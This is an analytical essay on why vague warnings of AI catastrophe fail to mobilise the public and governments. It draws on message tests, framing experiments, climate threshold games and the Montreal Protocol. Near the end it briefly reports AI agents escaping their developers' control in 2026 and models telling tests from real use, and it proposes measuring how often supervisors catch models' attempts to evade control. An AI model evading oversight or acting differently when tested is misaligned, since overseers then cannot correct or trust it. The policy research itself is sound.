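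The themes also differ in several ways at once. Losing a job is more familiar than extinction, easier to imagine and much less deadly, so the test can't show which of these differences mattered. Comparing existential risk with weapons of mass destruction is more useful, because both involve mass death but weapons have a much clearer pathway. Weapons scored higher, which fits the idea that a clearer pathway helps. But people have feared such weapons for decades, and Trippenbach and colleagues think current security worries probably raised the score.

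All four authors work for organisations involved in campaigning or policy on AI: the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. The paper is openly a plan for mobilising the public. It proposes campaigning first on everyday harms, then using the resulting pressure to win independent audits, safety tests and liability rules that would also help prevent catastrophes. The message test supports this strategy, but its designers chose both the themes and the messages, so it would be valuable for independent researchers to repeat it. The authors concede that a campaign about everyday harms might achieve only age limits for chatbots.

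In June 2025, Seismic had also surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. People ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. When asked about particular effects of AI, 57% were concerned about jobs and 60% about relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues cite several polls, including Seismic's, in which around 60% were concerned about loss of control. The questions weren't identical, but people seem to worry about losing control of AI roughly as much as about its effect on jobs. A lack of concern therefore doesn't easily explain why messages about extinction scored lower.

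Seismic sorted respondents into 20 groups by their answers to 15 questions about AI and society, then looked for the groups most likely to take political action over AI. One of these, the "World Guardians", represents 31.2 million people across the five countries. They vote and sign petitions more than most people, and 60% think there is too little AI regulation. They also think their own jobs are fairly safe and worry more about future generations, so a message about personal job loss may be the wrong one for some of the people most willing to act.

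### Death, growth and personal experience

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail to mobilise people:

- People avoid thoughts of death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defensive, so they cling to their existing beliefs and dismiss the message.
- People underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, but few people would guess so much. A scenario in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement can therefore feel unrealistic.
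- People lack personal reference points. They engage more easily with information they can relate to their own lives, and no one has experienced an AI takeover.

Their data don't test any of these mechanisms directly, which they acknowledge, and they call for controlled experiments. The message test still provides some clues. If avoiding thoughts of death were the main obstacle, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have scored badly, but they outscored messages about inequality. Messages about jobs and children did well, which fits the idea of personal reference points, although messages about children also came second among people without children. The test didn't vary how fast AI would improve, so it provides no evidence about the exponential growth mechanism.

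Search data also suggest that personal stories matter. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after the extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit, then rose in August 2025 during news coverage of a teenager's suicide after conversations with an AI. Many parents could imagine that happening to their own child. But Trippenbach and colleagues accept that search volume is volatile and doesn't necessarily lead to lasting political pressure.

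The best tests of personal reference points come from research on topics other than AI risk. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write a story in which a distant risk has come true in their own lives. One group used the system this way, a second read an expert-written story on the same issue, and a third used the system to write about something unrelated. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding, and another, with 894, was about a cyberattack on satellites.

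Writing a personal story made the risk feel closer than the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.38 in the other. The effect on policy attitudes varied much more, at 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and 0.54 for satellite security. Compared with unrelated writing, the effect on attitudes to science funding was too small to distinguish from zero.

Making a risk feel personal can therefore change policy support considerably, but it doesn't always. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less polarising. They also used more detailed policy questions in that experiment, which may explain some of the difference. The expert's story about satellites already described the everyday consequences of an attack, so both groups had a concrete danger in mind. The extra effect probably came from connecting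 that danger to people's own lives, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a vague danger becomes specific.

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, which holds that people think about near events concretely and distant events abstractly. Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood, in *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, point out that researchers had not yet measured the theory's basic effects precisely in large, preregistered studies, which fix their analysis in advance. This weakened the case for expecting a nearer date to make AI feel more concrete.

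### What warnings of catastrophe change

Some critics, including El Louadi, argue that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks, such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite all the texts in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in style.

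In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. Ratings on a five-point scale rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, which gave weaker evidence of an increase. That result was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

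The experiments showed no consistent sign that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result close to statistical significance after correction. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. This is fairly good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make the public forget about bias or misinformation. It doesn't show whether legislators, who have limited time, would neglect one danger while working on another.

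Participants rated existential and immediate risks as about equally serious if they happened, but thought existential risks were less likely. The public therefore seems largely to accept that the harm would be as severe as the extinction statement warned. To persuade people who doubt that a catastrophe is likely, a warning would have to explain why it might happen.

In the earlier experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also asked about a petition for responsible AI development and about support for AI policies. Their main results are about how people judged the risks, so we can't tell from them whether the headlines led people to demand political action.

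*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used longer texts. As part of a study that ran from January to May 2026, 97 Americans answered questions before and after reading excerpts from three articles about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI safe. The evidence on whether their fear of losing control changed was inconclusive.

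The drop in confidence in testing is somewhat uncertain because the questions about testing differed before and after the reading. Its political effect is also unclear, since a reader who loses faith in safety tests might demand better ones or decide testing is pointless. Hou and colleagues didn't ask which laws people wanted.

Another 718 participants read more neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. Whether the articles described the systems in human terms made little difference to participants' opinions. Campaigners may therefore persuade more people by changing the content of a warning than by describing AI in more human terms.

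In March 2026, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a talk at Harvard warning about AI risk and then took questions, for about an hour in all. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote, reports results for the 89 people who answered surveys before and after the event. Their average estimate of the risk of extinction or a similar disaster rose by about six percentage points, to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had known little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them. The study had no control group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker.

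Beforehand, 93% of the audience already agreed with the extinction statement, so support could hardly rise, and 96% agreed afterwards. Agreement was also common among people who hadn't chosen to attend such an event, with 70% of American voters agreeing with the same sentence in a July 2023 poll. But people can agree with it without supporting any particular law.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

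Decision-makers may react differently from the public. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023 for *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and AI became a major public topic. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

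Of the officials Hatz and colleagues surveyed, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and about a quarter answered "don't know" when asked how AI would affect the chance of a war between great powers. Most still wanted regulation, so they evidently didn't need a well-specified danger to support it in principle. But "regulation" is itself vague, and 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make AI decisions in the next few years.

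Hatz and colleagues compared surveys rather than running an experiment, so they can't separate the effect of ChatGPT's release from that of other events between the surveys. The release plausibly caused the change, because officials could try ChatGPT and see for themselves what AI could do, even though this didn't show them when or how a catastrophe might occur.

Respondents disagreed more about particular policies. Support was 72% for rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair, but only 24% for a universal basic income. Democrats and Republicans mostly expected similar effects from AI but differed more over what government should do, so a clearer account of the danger wouldn't necessarily resolve their disagreement. But party positions may not have hardened yet. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) observe that AI has not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies,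 even though it is widely expected to transform the economy.

### From concern to action

People may react more strongly to a risk when they can do something about it themselves. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* reports an experiment with 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain. Information about AI displacing workers reduced their intention to adopt or promote AI by 0.4–0.5 standard deviations. Menon and Zhang's respondents read forecasts of job losses, but their policy preferences hardly changed. This may be because managers can influence whether their companies use AI, whereas ordinary citizens can't introduce a retraining programme. The difference could also come from the material, since the managers watched videos about recent evidence instead of reading forecasts.

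| Experiment | Concern | Policy support | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC Merced, on Menon and Zhang's dates for job losses | Higher after the forecasts overall, but generally no higher for nearer dates | No clear change | Not in the reported results |
| Trippenbach and colleagues, on message themes | Not part of the test | Not part of the test | Jobs ranked first and existential risk last, by stated preference |
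| Hoes and Gilardi, on existential-risk headlines | AI seemed more capable of catastrophe | Not in the main results | Not in the main results |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues, on personal stories compared with an expert's story | Both risks felt closer | Slightly higher for science funding, much higher for satellite security | More willing to oppose cuts to satellite security |
| Hou and colleagues, on articles about catastrophe | More negative view of AI's effect on society | Not measured | Not measured |

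Messages change people's concern more easily than their support for policies, and the experiments measured only stated preferences or intentions, not actions. Campaigners who cite a rise in concern as evidence that a message will change the law are therefore assuming that concern will lead to policy support and that stated support will lead to action. The experiments also measured reactions soon after a single exposure. Years of news coverage could have a larger effect, or people could get used to the warnings.

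### The missing experiment

None of these experiments independently varied the date of an AI catastrophe and the description of how it would happen. An experiment could do this with six versions of a short warning, all stating the same harm and probability, such as ten million deaths and 10%. Two versions would give the date as 2030, two would give it as 2060, and two would give no date. In each pair, one version would say only that AI could cause the catastrophe, and the other would explain how, for example through a system that escapes its developer's control and shuts down power grids. A control group would read an unrelated text.

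Including versions without a date would show whether people respond to having any date or only to a near one. They would react more strongly to both 2030 and 2060 than to no date in the first case, and only to 2030 in the second. The researchers should also ask how believable each warning was, because Menon and Zhang's 2026 forecast may have failed because people didn't find it believable. They could repeat the experiment with AGI monopolisation, but would have to choose a different harm, since a monopoly would not necessarily kill anyone.

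Respondents would first rate their concern and rank AI against problems such as housing and health care. They would then choose between specific policies with stated drawbacks, such as a safety test that delays new AI products by six months. Finally, they could send a real message to their representative or give part of their payment to a campaign. Researchers should ask some of them the same questions again a month later to see whether any effect lasts.

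If describing the pathway to catastrophe more clearly increased both policy support and real action, vagueness would be an obstacle to getting the public to act. If it increased only concern, campaigners would need to look for other obstacles, perhaps distrust of the government to act or a belief that individual efforts don't matter. Even if it had no effect on the public, vagueness might still hinder the people who draft laws.

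The experiment would need about 3,100 people, split into two equal groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations from explaining the pathway. Testing whether a nearer date matters more when the pathway is clear would take more people, because it means comparing two differences. With two dates and two descriptions, detecting an interaction of the same size would take about 12,500 people, somewhat more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their three experiments together.

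## Climate tipping points: experiments on uncertain thresholds

Even if voters and officials took the danger from AI seriously, their governments would still have to act together, and each would have reason to leave the burden to the others. Climate negotiators have struggled with the same problem for decades. They fear tipping points, such as a level of warming beyond which a polar ice sheet collapses, but nobody knows exactly where they are. Economists have modelled this problem mathematically and paid volunteers to play it as a game. In most of the games, people cooperated well when they knew where the threshold was and much less well when they didn't.

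### What one more unit of effort is worth

In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2013) explains why a known threshold makes cooperation easier. In a simplified version of his model, N countries can each cut emissions at a cost of c per unit. If their combined cuts fall short of a threshold, a catastrophe costs each country an amount X.

Suppose ten countries know they need 150 units in total, and nine have each agreed to provide 15. The tenth can pay 15c and prevent the catastrophe, or pay nothing and lose X. It will pay if X is larger than 15c. If the others do nothing, however, it can't reach 150 alone and has no reason to try. Economists call this a coordination problem. The countries all prefer the same outcome and only need to be confident that the others will do their part. A treaty can give them that confidence.

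Now suppose the threshold could lie anywhere between a and b with equal probability. Within that range, one more unit raises the chance of avoiding the catastrophe by 1/(b − a). On average, that unit saves:

- X/(b − a) for the country that pays for it
- N·X/(b − a) for the whole group

If c lies between these two amounts, the group should pay for the unit, but no country will do so out of self-interest. The coordination problem has become a prisoners' dilemma, in which each country does better by holding back, but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. This is because a small shortfall makes the catastrophe only slightly more likely when the threshold is uncertain, whereas countries would lose the whole of X if they fell just short of a known threshold.

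Very little uncertainty is enough to have this effect. Barrett works through an example with 20 countries and a threshold of 600 units, in a fuller model in which costs rise with effort and every cut also slows gradual warming. If the countries know the threshold, avoiding it is worthwhile for the group when the catastrophe would cost each country at least 50, and they can coordinate to avoid it when the cost is at least 421. If they know only that the threshold lies between 590 and 610, those figures become 55 and 8,703. The uncertainty hardly changes what the countries ought to do together, but the loss has to be about twenty times larger before self-interest will lead them to eliminate the risk.

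Uncertainty about the size of the loss does far less harm than uncertainty about the threshold. If a catastrophe might cost each country either 10 or 20, with equal probability, a country that knows the threshold would lose 15 on average by falling short. If it cares only about averages, it will make the same decision as if the loss were certain to be 15. Barrett's example is the millennium bug. Engineers knew exactly when computer clocks would reach the year 2000, but not how much damage would follow.

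### The game with poker chips

Barrett and fellow economist Astrid Dannenberg tested these predictions in a laboratory experiment published in 2012. Uncertainty about the threshold made cooperation collapse, but uncertainty about the loss did not affect whether groups cooperated. *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) compares a known threshold, an unknown threshold and no threshold. Its 300 participants, students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, were in groups of ten, with ten groups for each version.

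Each player could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and up to ten expensive ones at €1. Every chip bought earned each of the ten players €0.05, which represented the benefit of slowing gradual warming. In the two versions with a threshold, every player lost €15 if the group bought too few chips. The known threshold was 150 chips. The unknown one could be anywhere from 100 to 200, and a computerised wheel selected it after the players had made their choices. A group could buy only 100 cheap chips in total, so it had to buy expensive ones to avoid the loss.

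With the known threshold, a player whose nine partners had bought 15 chips each could save €6 by buying none, but would then lose €15.75. With the unknown threshold, each expensive chip reduced its buyer's expected loss by €0.15 (€15/100). Including the €0.05 that every chip earned, each €1 spent on an expensive chip returned €0.20 to the buyer and €2.00 to the group as a whole. A player who held back all ten expensive chips would save €10 and lose only €2 on average. If all ten players did this, the group would have at most 100 chips and practically no chance of avoiding the loss.

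Most groups did roughly what the model predicts. When the threshold was known, the average group bought 151 chips, and eight of the ten groups avoided the catastrophe. When it was unknown, the average group bought 77 chips, nine groups had no chance of avoiding the catastrophe, and the tenth had a 7% chance.

Before buying anything, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, though neither was binding. With the known threshold, they proposed 152 chips on average, pledged about 150 in total and bought 151. With the unknown threshold, they proposed 166, pledged about 160 and bought fewer than half that number. When the threshold was known, 98% of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, compared with 18% when it was unknown. The players with an unknown threshold evidently understood that the group needed to do more, since they proposed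 and pledged more than the others.

Fear of a catastrophe made groups do more even when nobody knew where the threshold was. They bought 77 chips on average, compared with 49 in groups without a threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that climate negotiators were right to emphasise "dangerous" change, because doing so probably increased their efforts. Warnings about AI might similarly make governments do more than they would for ordinary harms, but not enough to prevent the catastrophe.

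### How narrow the range has to be

In the model of the chip game, buying an expensive chip pays for the individual only if €15 divided by the width of the range, plus €0.05, is at least €1. The model therefore predicts that uncertainty should start to matter once the range is wider than 15/(1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with 500 students and five thresholds, all centred on 150.

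| Threshold in chips | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe, out of ten | Players who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 (the other six had at least a 30% chance) | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 | 18% |

Behaviour changed sharply between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as the model had predicted. The success rates are rough because there were only ten groups for each threshold, but they differ too much on either side of this change for chance to be a plausible explanation.

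The dividing line depends on how much the catastrophe would cost, so these results don't mean that every threshold has to be known to within 10%. If the catastrophe had cost each player €150 instead of €15, the line would have been at about 158 chips, and even the range from 100 to 200 would have been narrow enough. According to Climate Central, Barrett thinks uncertainty about the real climate threshold would have to fall nearly to zero before countries stopped having an incentive to do too little, and that it never will.

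### When nobody knows the odds

The players in these games knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely, but there are no agreed probabilities for AI. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014), in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, studied thresholds with unknown probabilities, using 180 students in groups of six. Each player started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ended up below the threshold, every player lost 90% of their remaining money.

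One set of groups knew that the threshold was €120. Another knew that it could be any multiple of €20 from zero to €240, with equal probability. For the remaining groups, a student in another room had decided how likely each amount was, and neither the players nor the experimenters knew those odds. Average contributions were €121 with a known threshold, €101 with known odds and €83 with unknown odds. All ten groups reached €120 in the first case, two in the second and none in the third.

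These results are less bleak than they look. When the threshold could be anywhere from zero to €240, a group maximised its expected earnings by contributing €100, because each further payment left the players with less money to protect. The groups that knew the odds contributed almost exactly €100 on average, so most of their shortfall from €120 was sensible. The additional harm from not knowing the odds is also uncertain. When Dannenberg and colleagues directly compared groups that knew the odds with groups that didn't, they found no statistically clear difference after accounting for the groups' first proposals and payments.

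In both uncertain conditions, groups that paid more in the first round also paid much more afterwards, whereas proposals only weakly predicted later payments. When nobody knew the odds, 40% of players reported investing less than planned because their partners had invested little, compared with 3% when the threshold was known. Some groups may have been generous throughout, so this doesn't prove that early payments caused later ones. But it suggests that an AI developer would reassure rivals more by delaying a profitable model than by signing a statement.

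### Warnings that arrive halfway

Climate scientists hope to detect signals that a tipping point is near. One possible signal is "critical slowing down", in which a system recovers more slowly from disturbances as it approaches a tipping point. Such a signal would narrow the range of possible thresholds, but only after countries had spent years making decisions under uncertainty. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, reproduced this situation in a ten-round game, much like Dannenberg's, with 240 people in Australia. Some groups received an unexpected warning before the sixth round.

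| What the groups knew about the threshold | Groups that contributed at least $120 |
|---|---|
| $120 throughout | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | 30% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 after a warning | 40% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 after a warning | 70% |

The precise warning clearly increased contributions in the second half of the game, while the vaguer one had no clear effect. The success rate rose from 30% to 70%, but with only ten groups in each condition, this could be due to chance. Even after the precise warning, only two of the ten groups contributed the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety, though it would have cost each player just $2 more than an equal share of $120. On average, the ten groups still had a 39% chance of catastrophe.

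Groups that faced the wide range throughout still had a 42% chance of success on average, compared with almost none in the chip game. Hurlstone and colleagues think uncertainty may do less damage when people play repeatedly and can see what others have contributed. But much of the difference comes from the range itself, which started at zero, so a group that contributed about $101 had a 42% chance. In the chip game, the threshold was at least 100, so a group that contributed 77 chips could not reach it.

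A warning could also reveal that the threshold is closer than people had thought. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, a larger follow-up by Hurlstone, White and Newell in 2026, tested this with 750 people in groups of five. Some groups began with a threshold between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through that it actually lay between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155.

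The groups responded by contributing much more, but often not enough. After the more precise warning, every group reached 100 tokens, compared with 80% of those that received no warning. Only 36% reached 150, which was not clearly better than the 28% among groups that had known from the start that the threshold lay between 100 and 200. The rules let a group's five players contribute at most 100 tokens in total over the last five rounds, so a group that had contributed fewer than 50 by halfway could no longer reach 150.

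Some groups were told the exact threshold. All of them reached it when it was 100 tokens, or half of the players' money, but only 64% did when it was 150, or three-quarters of their money. A clearly defined danger was therefore not enough to make every group cooperate when preventing it was expensive. AI bills in California and elsewhere followed a similar pattern, since the strictest ones tended to fail whether or not their definitions were clear.

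### Two degrees as a meeting point

In 1992 governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, which aims to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". They didn't specify what level of interference would be dangerous. At Copenhagen in 2009 they settled on a limit of 2°C of warming and attributed it to "the scientific view". A year later, in Cancún, they considered tightening the limit to 1.5°C, and the Paris Agreement includes both figures.

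Hurlstone and colleagues point out that researchers broadly agree that dangerous climate thresholds exist, but not on where they are. For example, evidence from the distant past suggests that the polar ice sheets become unstable at an atmospheric carbon dioxide concentration somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million. Scientists had not located a threshold at 2°C, so the temperature targets are better understood as focal points, which people choose because they expect others to choose them too. Governments can agree on a focal point without knowing the true threshold.

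But a focal point doesn't remove the incentive to leave the work to others. Countries know that overshooting 2°C by a hundredth of a degree may barely change the damage. The laboratory groups behaved similarly. In the game by Dannenberg and colleagues, the average first proposal was between €122 and €124 in all three conditions, so players found a common target even when they knew nothing about the odds. Only the groups with a known threshold reliably reached it.

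The history of climate diplomacy doesn't show that leaving "dangerous" undefined was the main problem. The vague wording may have helped governments agree in 1992, since none had to accept a particular limit. Barrett attributes the later Kyoto Protocol's failure mainly to its lack of an enforcement mechanism. The Copenhagen and Cancún agreements had a temperature target but no enforcement either, and greenhouse gas concentrations kept rising. Concentrations might have risen faster without the target, because governments would have had no common standard for judging one another's pledges.

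AI policy also has a focal point, the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations that several American bills use to decide which models to cover. It gives legislators a common figure for deciding who has to comply. But nobody claims that models become dangerous at exactly that level, so developers have no reason beyond the paperwork to fear going slightly over it.

### How far the results apply to AI

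The chip game's instructions didn't mention the climate, because Barrett and Dannenberg wanted to avoid any biases the students might have about it. The students were therefore responding to the game's costs and rewards, and people might respond the same way to any danger with a similar structure. Barrett suggests that his model could also apply to orbital debris and antibiotic resistance. It could apply to AI if many developers each added a little risk and together crossed a threshold they couldn't see. The accumulative catastrophe that Kasirzadeh describes has roughly this structure.

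A sudden loss of control over AI might not work like the chip game, where other players could make up for someone who bought too few chips. One careless developer could cause the catastrophe alone, however careful the others were, so preventing it would require restraint from all of them.

The game also offers no prize for crossing the threshold first, whereas the first developer or state to reach AGI may gain enormous wealth and power. A prize can make cooperation fail even when everyone knows the threshold. With a known threshold of 150 chips, a player who bought nothing would end up €9.75 worse off than one who cooperated. If the experimenters had offered €10 to anyone who was alone in buying nothing, that choice would have been more profitable than cooperating, and a better definition of the danger wouldn't have helped.

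The model fits AGI monopolisation even less well, because all the players in the game lose the same amount if they cross the threshold, whereas in a monopoly the winner gains and the others lose. The developer best able to prevent a monopoly therefore has the least reason to do so.

The players also assumed that a threshold existed, because the experimenters had told them so. Many AI researchers doubt that there is any point at which AI would cause a catastrophe. If the players in the chip game had thought there was only a 50% chance that a threshold existed, their expected loss would have fallen from €15 to €7.50, and the dividing line from 15.8 chips to 7.9. The 10-chip range from 145 to 155, which was narrow enough for fairly good cooperation, would then have been too wide. Doubt about whether a threshold exists therefore makes uncertainty about its location more damaging to cooperation.

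Nobody lobbied the players either. Each player decided how much to pay, paid it and bore any loss. A government considering restrictions on AI hears from companies that would bear much of the cost, while the people who would benefit are spread across the world, and some are not yet born. A country might therefore fail to act even when acting would be in its own interest.

AI may be an easier problem than the climate, partly because far fewer participants matter, at least for now. With ten equal players, a dilemma arises whenever a unit of effort costs between one and ten times what it saves the player who pays for it. With two players, the range narrows to between one and two times. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* similarly argues that if avoiding a threshold depends on large emitters such as China and the United States, each has reason to act once it is confident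 that enough others will.

The possible loss from AI may also be much larger. In Barrett's model, a large enough loss makes it worthwhile for each country to act despite an uncertain threshold. Governments convinced that AI threatened extinction should therefore be willing to make great efforts without knowing exactly where the danger begins. Governments haven't made such efforts, so uncertainty about the threshold can't be the only reason. Some officials presumably doubt the danger, and others may believe their own country could develop the technology safely.

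### What an early warning for AI would have to show

In the laboratory experiments, a warning helped only when it gave a narrow range for the threshold. An incident can show that a danger is real without showing how close the threshold is. AI agents escaped their developers' control in 2026, which made loss of control easier to believe in, but nobody could tell from those escapes whether people would still be able to stop AI systems after one more generation of models, or after ten.

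A useful signal would therefore track something that gets steadily worse as AI becomes more capable. For example, human supervisors might catch 99% of a model's attempts to evade control in one generation, 95% in the next and 80% in the third. If governments had already agreed that any rate below 90% was unacceptable, they would know that the third generation had crossed the line. They still wouldn't know whether 90% was the true threshold, but they would have a focal point based on a measurement.

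Everyone would also have to believe the signal. In the laboratory groups that received a warning, every player got the same message from the computer and had no reason to suspect it. AI developers run many of the tests on their own models, and some models can distinguish a test from real use. A rival government might dismiss a warning from an American AI lab as an attempt to slow its progress. Climate scientists have a related problem, because critical slowing down can miss some thresholds and suggest others that don't exist.

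The warning also has to come early enough to act on. Barrett and Dannenberg expect climate signals to arrive late, when countries may have few immediate options besides adapting to the damage or trying to engineer the climate. An AI developer can cancel a training run but can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Governments would save time by agreeing on a response in advance, as they did for asteroids with a 1% chance of impact.

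A warning about AI might also backfire. If evidence showed that AGI was near, every competitor would see that the prize was within reach, and some might speed up. Countries have no such reason to hurry towards a climate tipping point when they learn that one is near. A test that distinguished dangerous systems from merely powerful ones would reduce this problem, but none is generally accepted.

If nobody can locate the threshold, governments could create one by attaching a penalty to a visible limit. Barrett jokes that a doomsday machine would solve the climate problem if it were programmed to cause a catastrophe at a specified concentration of greenhouse gases. He seriously advises looking for ways to cooperate that don't depend on knowing the threshold, such as the trade restrictions in the ozone treaty. For AI, a comparable penalty might be to deny advanced chips to any country that exceeded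 an agreed limit on training. Countries wouldn't have to know where the catastrophe begins, but they would still have to agree on the limit and be able to detect violations.

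## The ozone layer: a treaty signed before the cause was settled

On 16 September 1987, a conference in Montreal adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve the use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Scientists suspected that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which absorbs harmful ultraviolet radiation high in the atmosphere, but the decisive evidence came six months after the treaty was adopted. The protocol shows that vagueness need not delay action, though it depended on conditions that only partly hold for AI.

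### From a hypothesis to a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what happens to CFCs released from spray cans. Most gases break down or rain out in the lower atmosphere, but CFCs are so stable that they drift up into the stratosphere and stay there for decades. Radiation eventually breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Two other researchers had argued a year earlier that chlorine in the stratosphere would destroy ozone in a chain reaction. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator of the treaty, recalled in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that the idea met a "firestorm" of criticism from scientists and businesses.

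The United States acted early. In 1977 Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health, so the agency didn't have to prove harm first. The country banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, according to Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992).

Other governments were slower. On 22 March 1985 they adopted a first treaty, the *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP, 1985). Countries that joined promised to do research, share information and control activities "should it be found" that these were likely to damage health or the environment by changing the ozone layer. The convention did not limit any chemicals, but the conference that adopted it asked UNEP to continue the talks on CFCs and hold another conference,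 if possible in 1987, to adopt binding controls.

Two months later, in May 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. American and Japanese satellites had missed this "ozone hole" because their computers automatically rejected readings so far below the models' predictions. Formal negotiations on controls opened in December 1986 and took nine months, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024).

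Governments had already signed the treaty when an international scientific panel reported, in March 1988, that CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers, had caused the hole. The panel also found that ozone had thinned over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere between 1969 and 1986.

### How unsettled the danger was

The US National Academy of Sciences repeatedly estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if it kept using CFCs. In 1982 it also estimated that each 1% of ozone lost would cause another 12,000 to 30,000 cases of skin cancer (Los Angeles Times, 1986). The last column of this table applies that rate to all four estimates of ozone loss.

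| Academy report | Eventual ozone loss | Implied extra cases of skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% | 90,000–225,000 |
| 1979 | 16.5% | 198,000–495,000 |
| 1982 | 5–9% | 60,000–270,000 |
| 1984 | 2–4% | 24,000–120,000 |

The estimate more than doubled in three years and then fell by at least three-quarters in five. Ozone loss was hard to estimate partly because the results depended heavily on assumptions about other gases, such as carbon dioxide, which cools the stratosphere and so slows the reactions that destroy ozone. Jacobs (1980) reported in *New assessments of ozone depletion* that a British government study described the significance of such estimates as doubtful. A government that relied only on the Academy's figures would have been less worried in 1985, when the Vienna talks ended, than at any time since 1976.

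The models also failed to predict the hole. According to Benedick, chlorine over Antarctica had risen from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to 2 without any visible effect, and then the springtime ozone collapsed. Unlike the volunteers in the climate experiments, the ozone negotiators didn't know that a threshold existed, and the atmosphere crossed it while they were still discussing whether to act.

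In September 1987 the negotiators knew that the Antarctic ozone hole was real and came back every year, but not what caused it. Most scientists treated it as an anomaly, Benedick recalled, because it didn't fit the theory and could have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had shown no significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live, and the few measurements of ultraviolet radiation at ground level showed a decrease. But the case against CFCs was getting stronger. That July, a team from the State University of New York had written in *Nature* that there was "little doubt" that chlorine chemistry was involved. During the final session in Montreal, a research expedition was flying instruments through the hole, but its first results came out two weeks after the conference ended.

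The ozone danger was uncertain but much less vague than an AI catastrophe. Scientists could describe a pathway from particular chemicals to a particular disease, though they couldn't yet prove it, and they could say how much illness a given loss of ozone would cause. They disagreed about how much ozone the world would lose and when. The treaty therefore shows that governments can act on an unproven pathway, but not that they would act when there is no agreed pathway, which is closer to the situation with loss of control over AI.

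### What made agreement possible

Skin cancer made the danger easy to understand, because voters didn't need to follow the chemistry to know that sunlight caused the disease. Benedick insisted that his delegation never exaggerate the science, so that opponents couldn't use an overstatement against it. Late in the talks, some members of the Reagan administration tried to weaken the American position and argued that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. The ridicule that followed helped bring the matter to President Reagan, who decided in favour of strong controls.

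A few large chemical companies dominated production, which made agreement manageable but also gave opponents a great deal of influence. Britain's ICI, France's Atochem and Germany's Hoechst supplied much of the data behind the European Community's resistance to controls, and Benedick's team once found an official Community instruction on Atochem's letterhead. In the United States, a coalition of about 500 companies that made or used CFCs accepted international controls in September 1986, three months before formal talks began.

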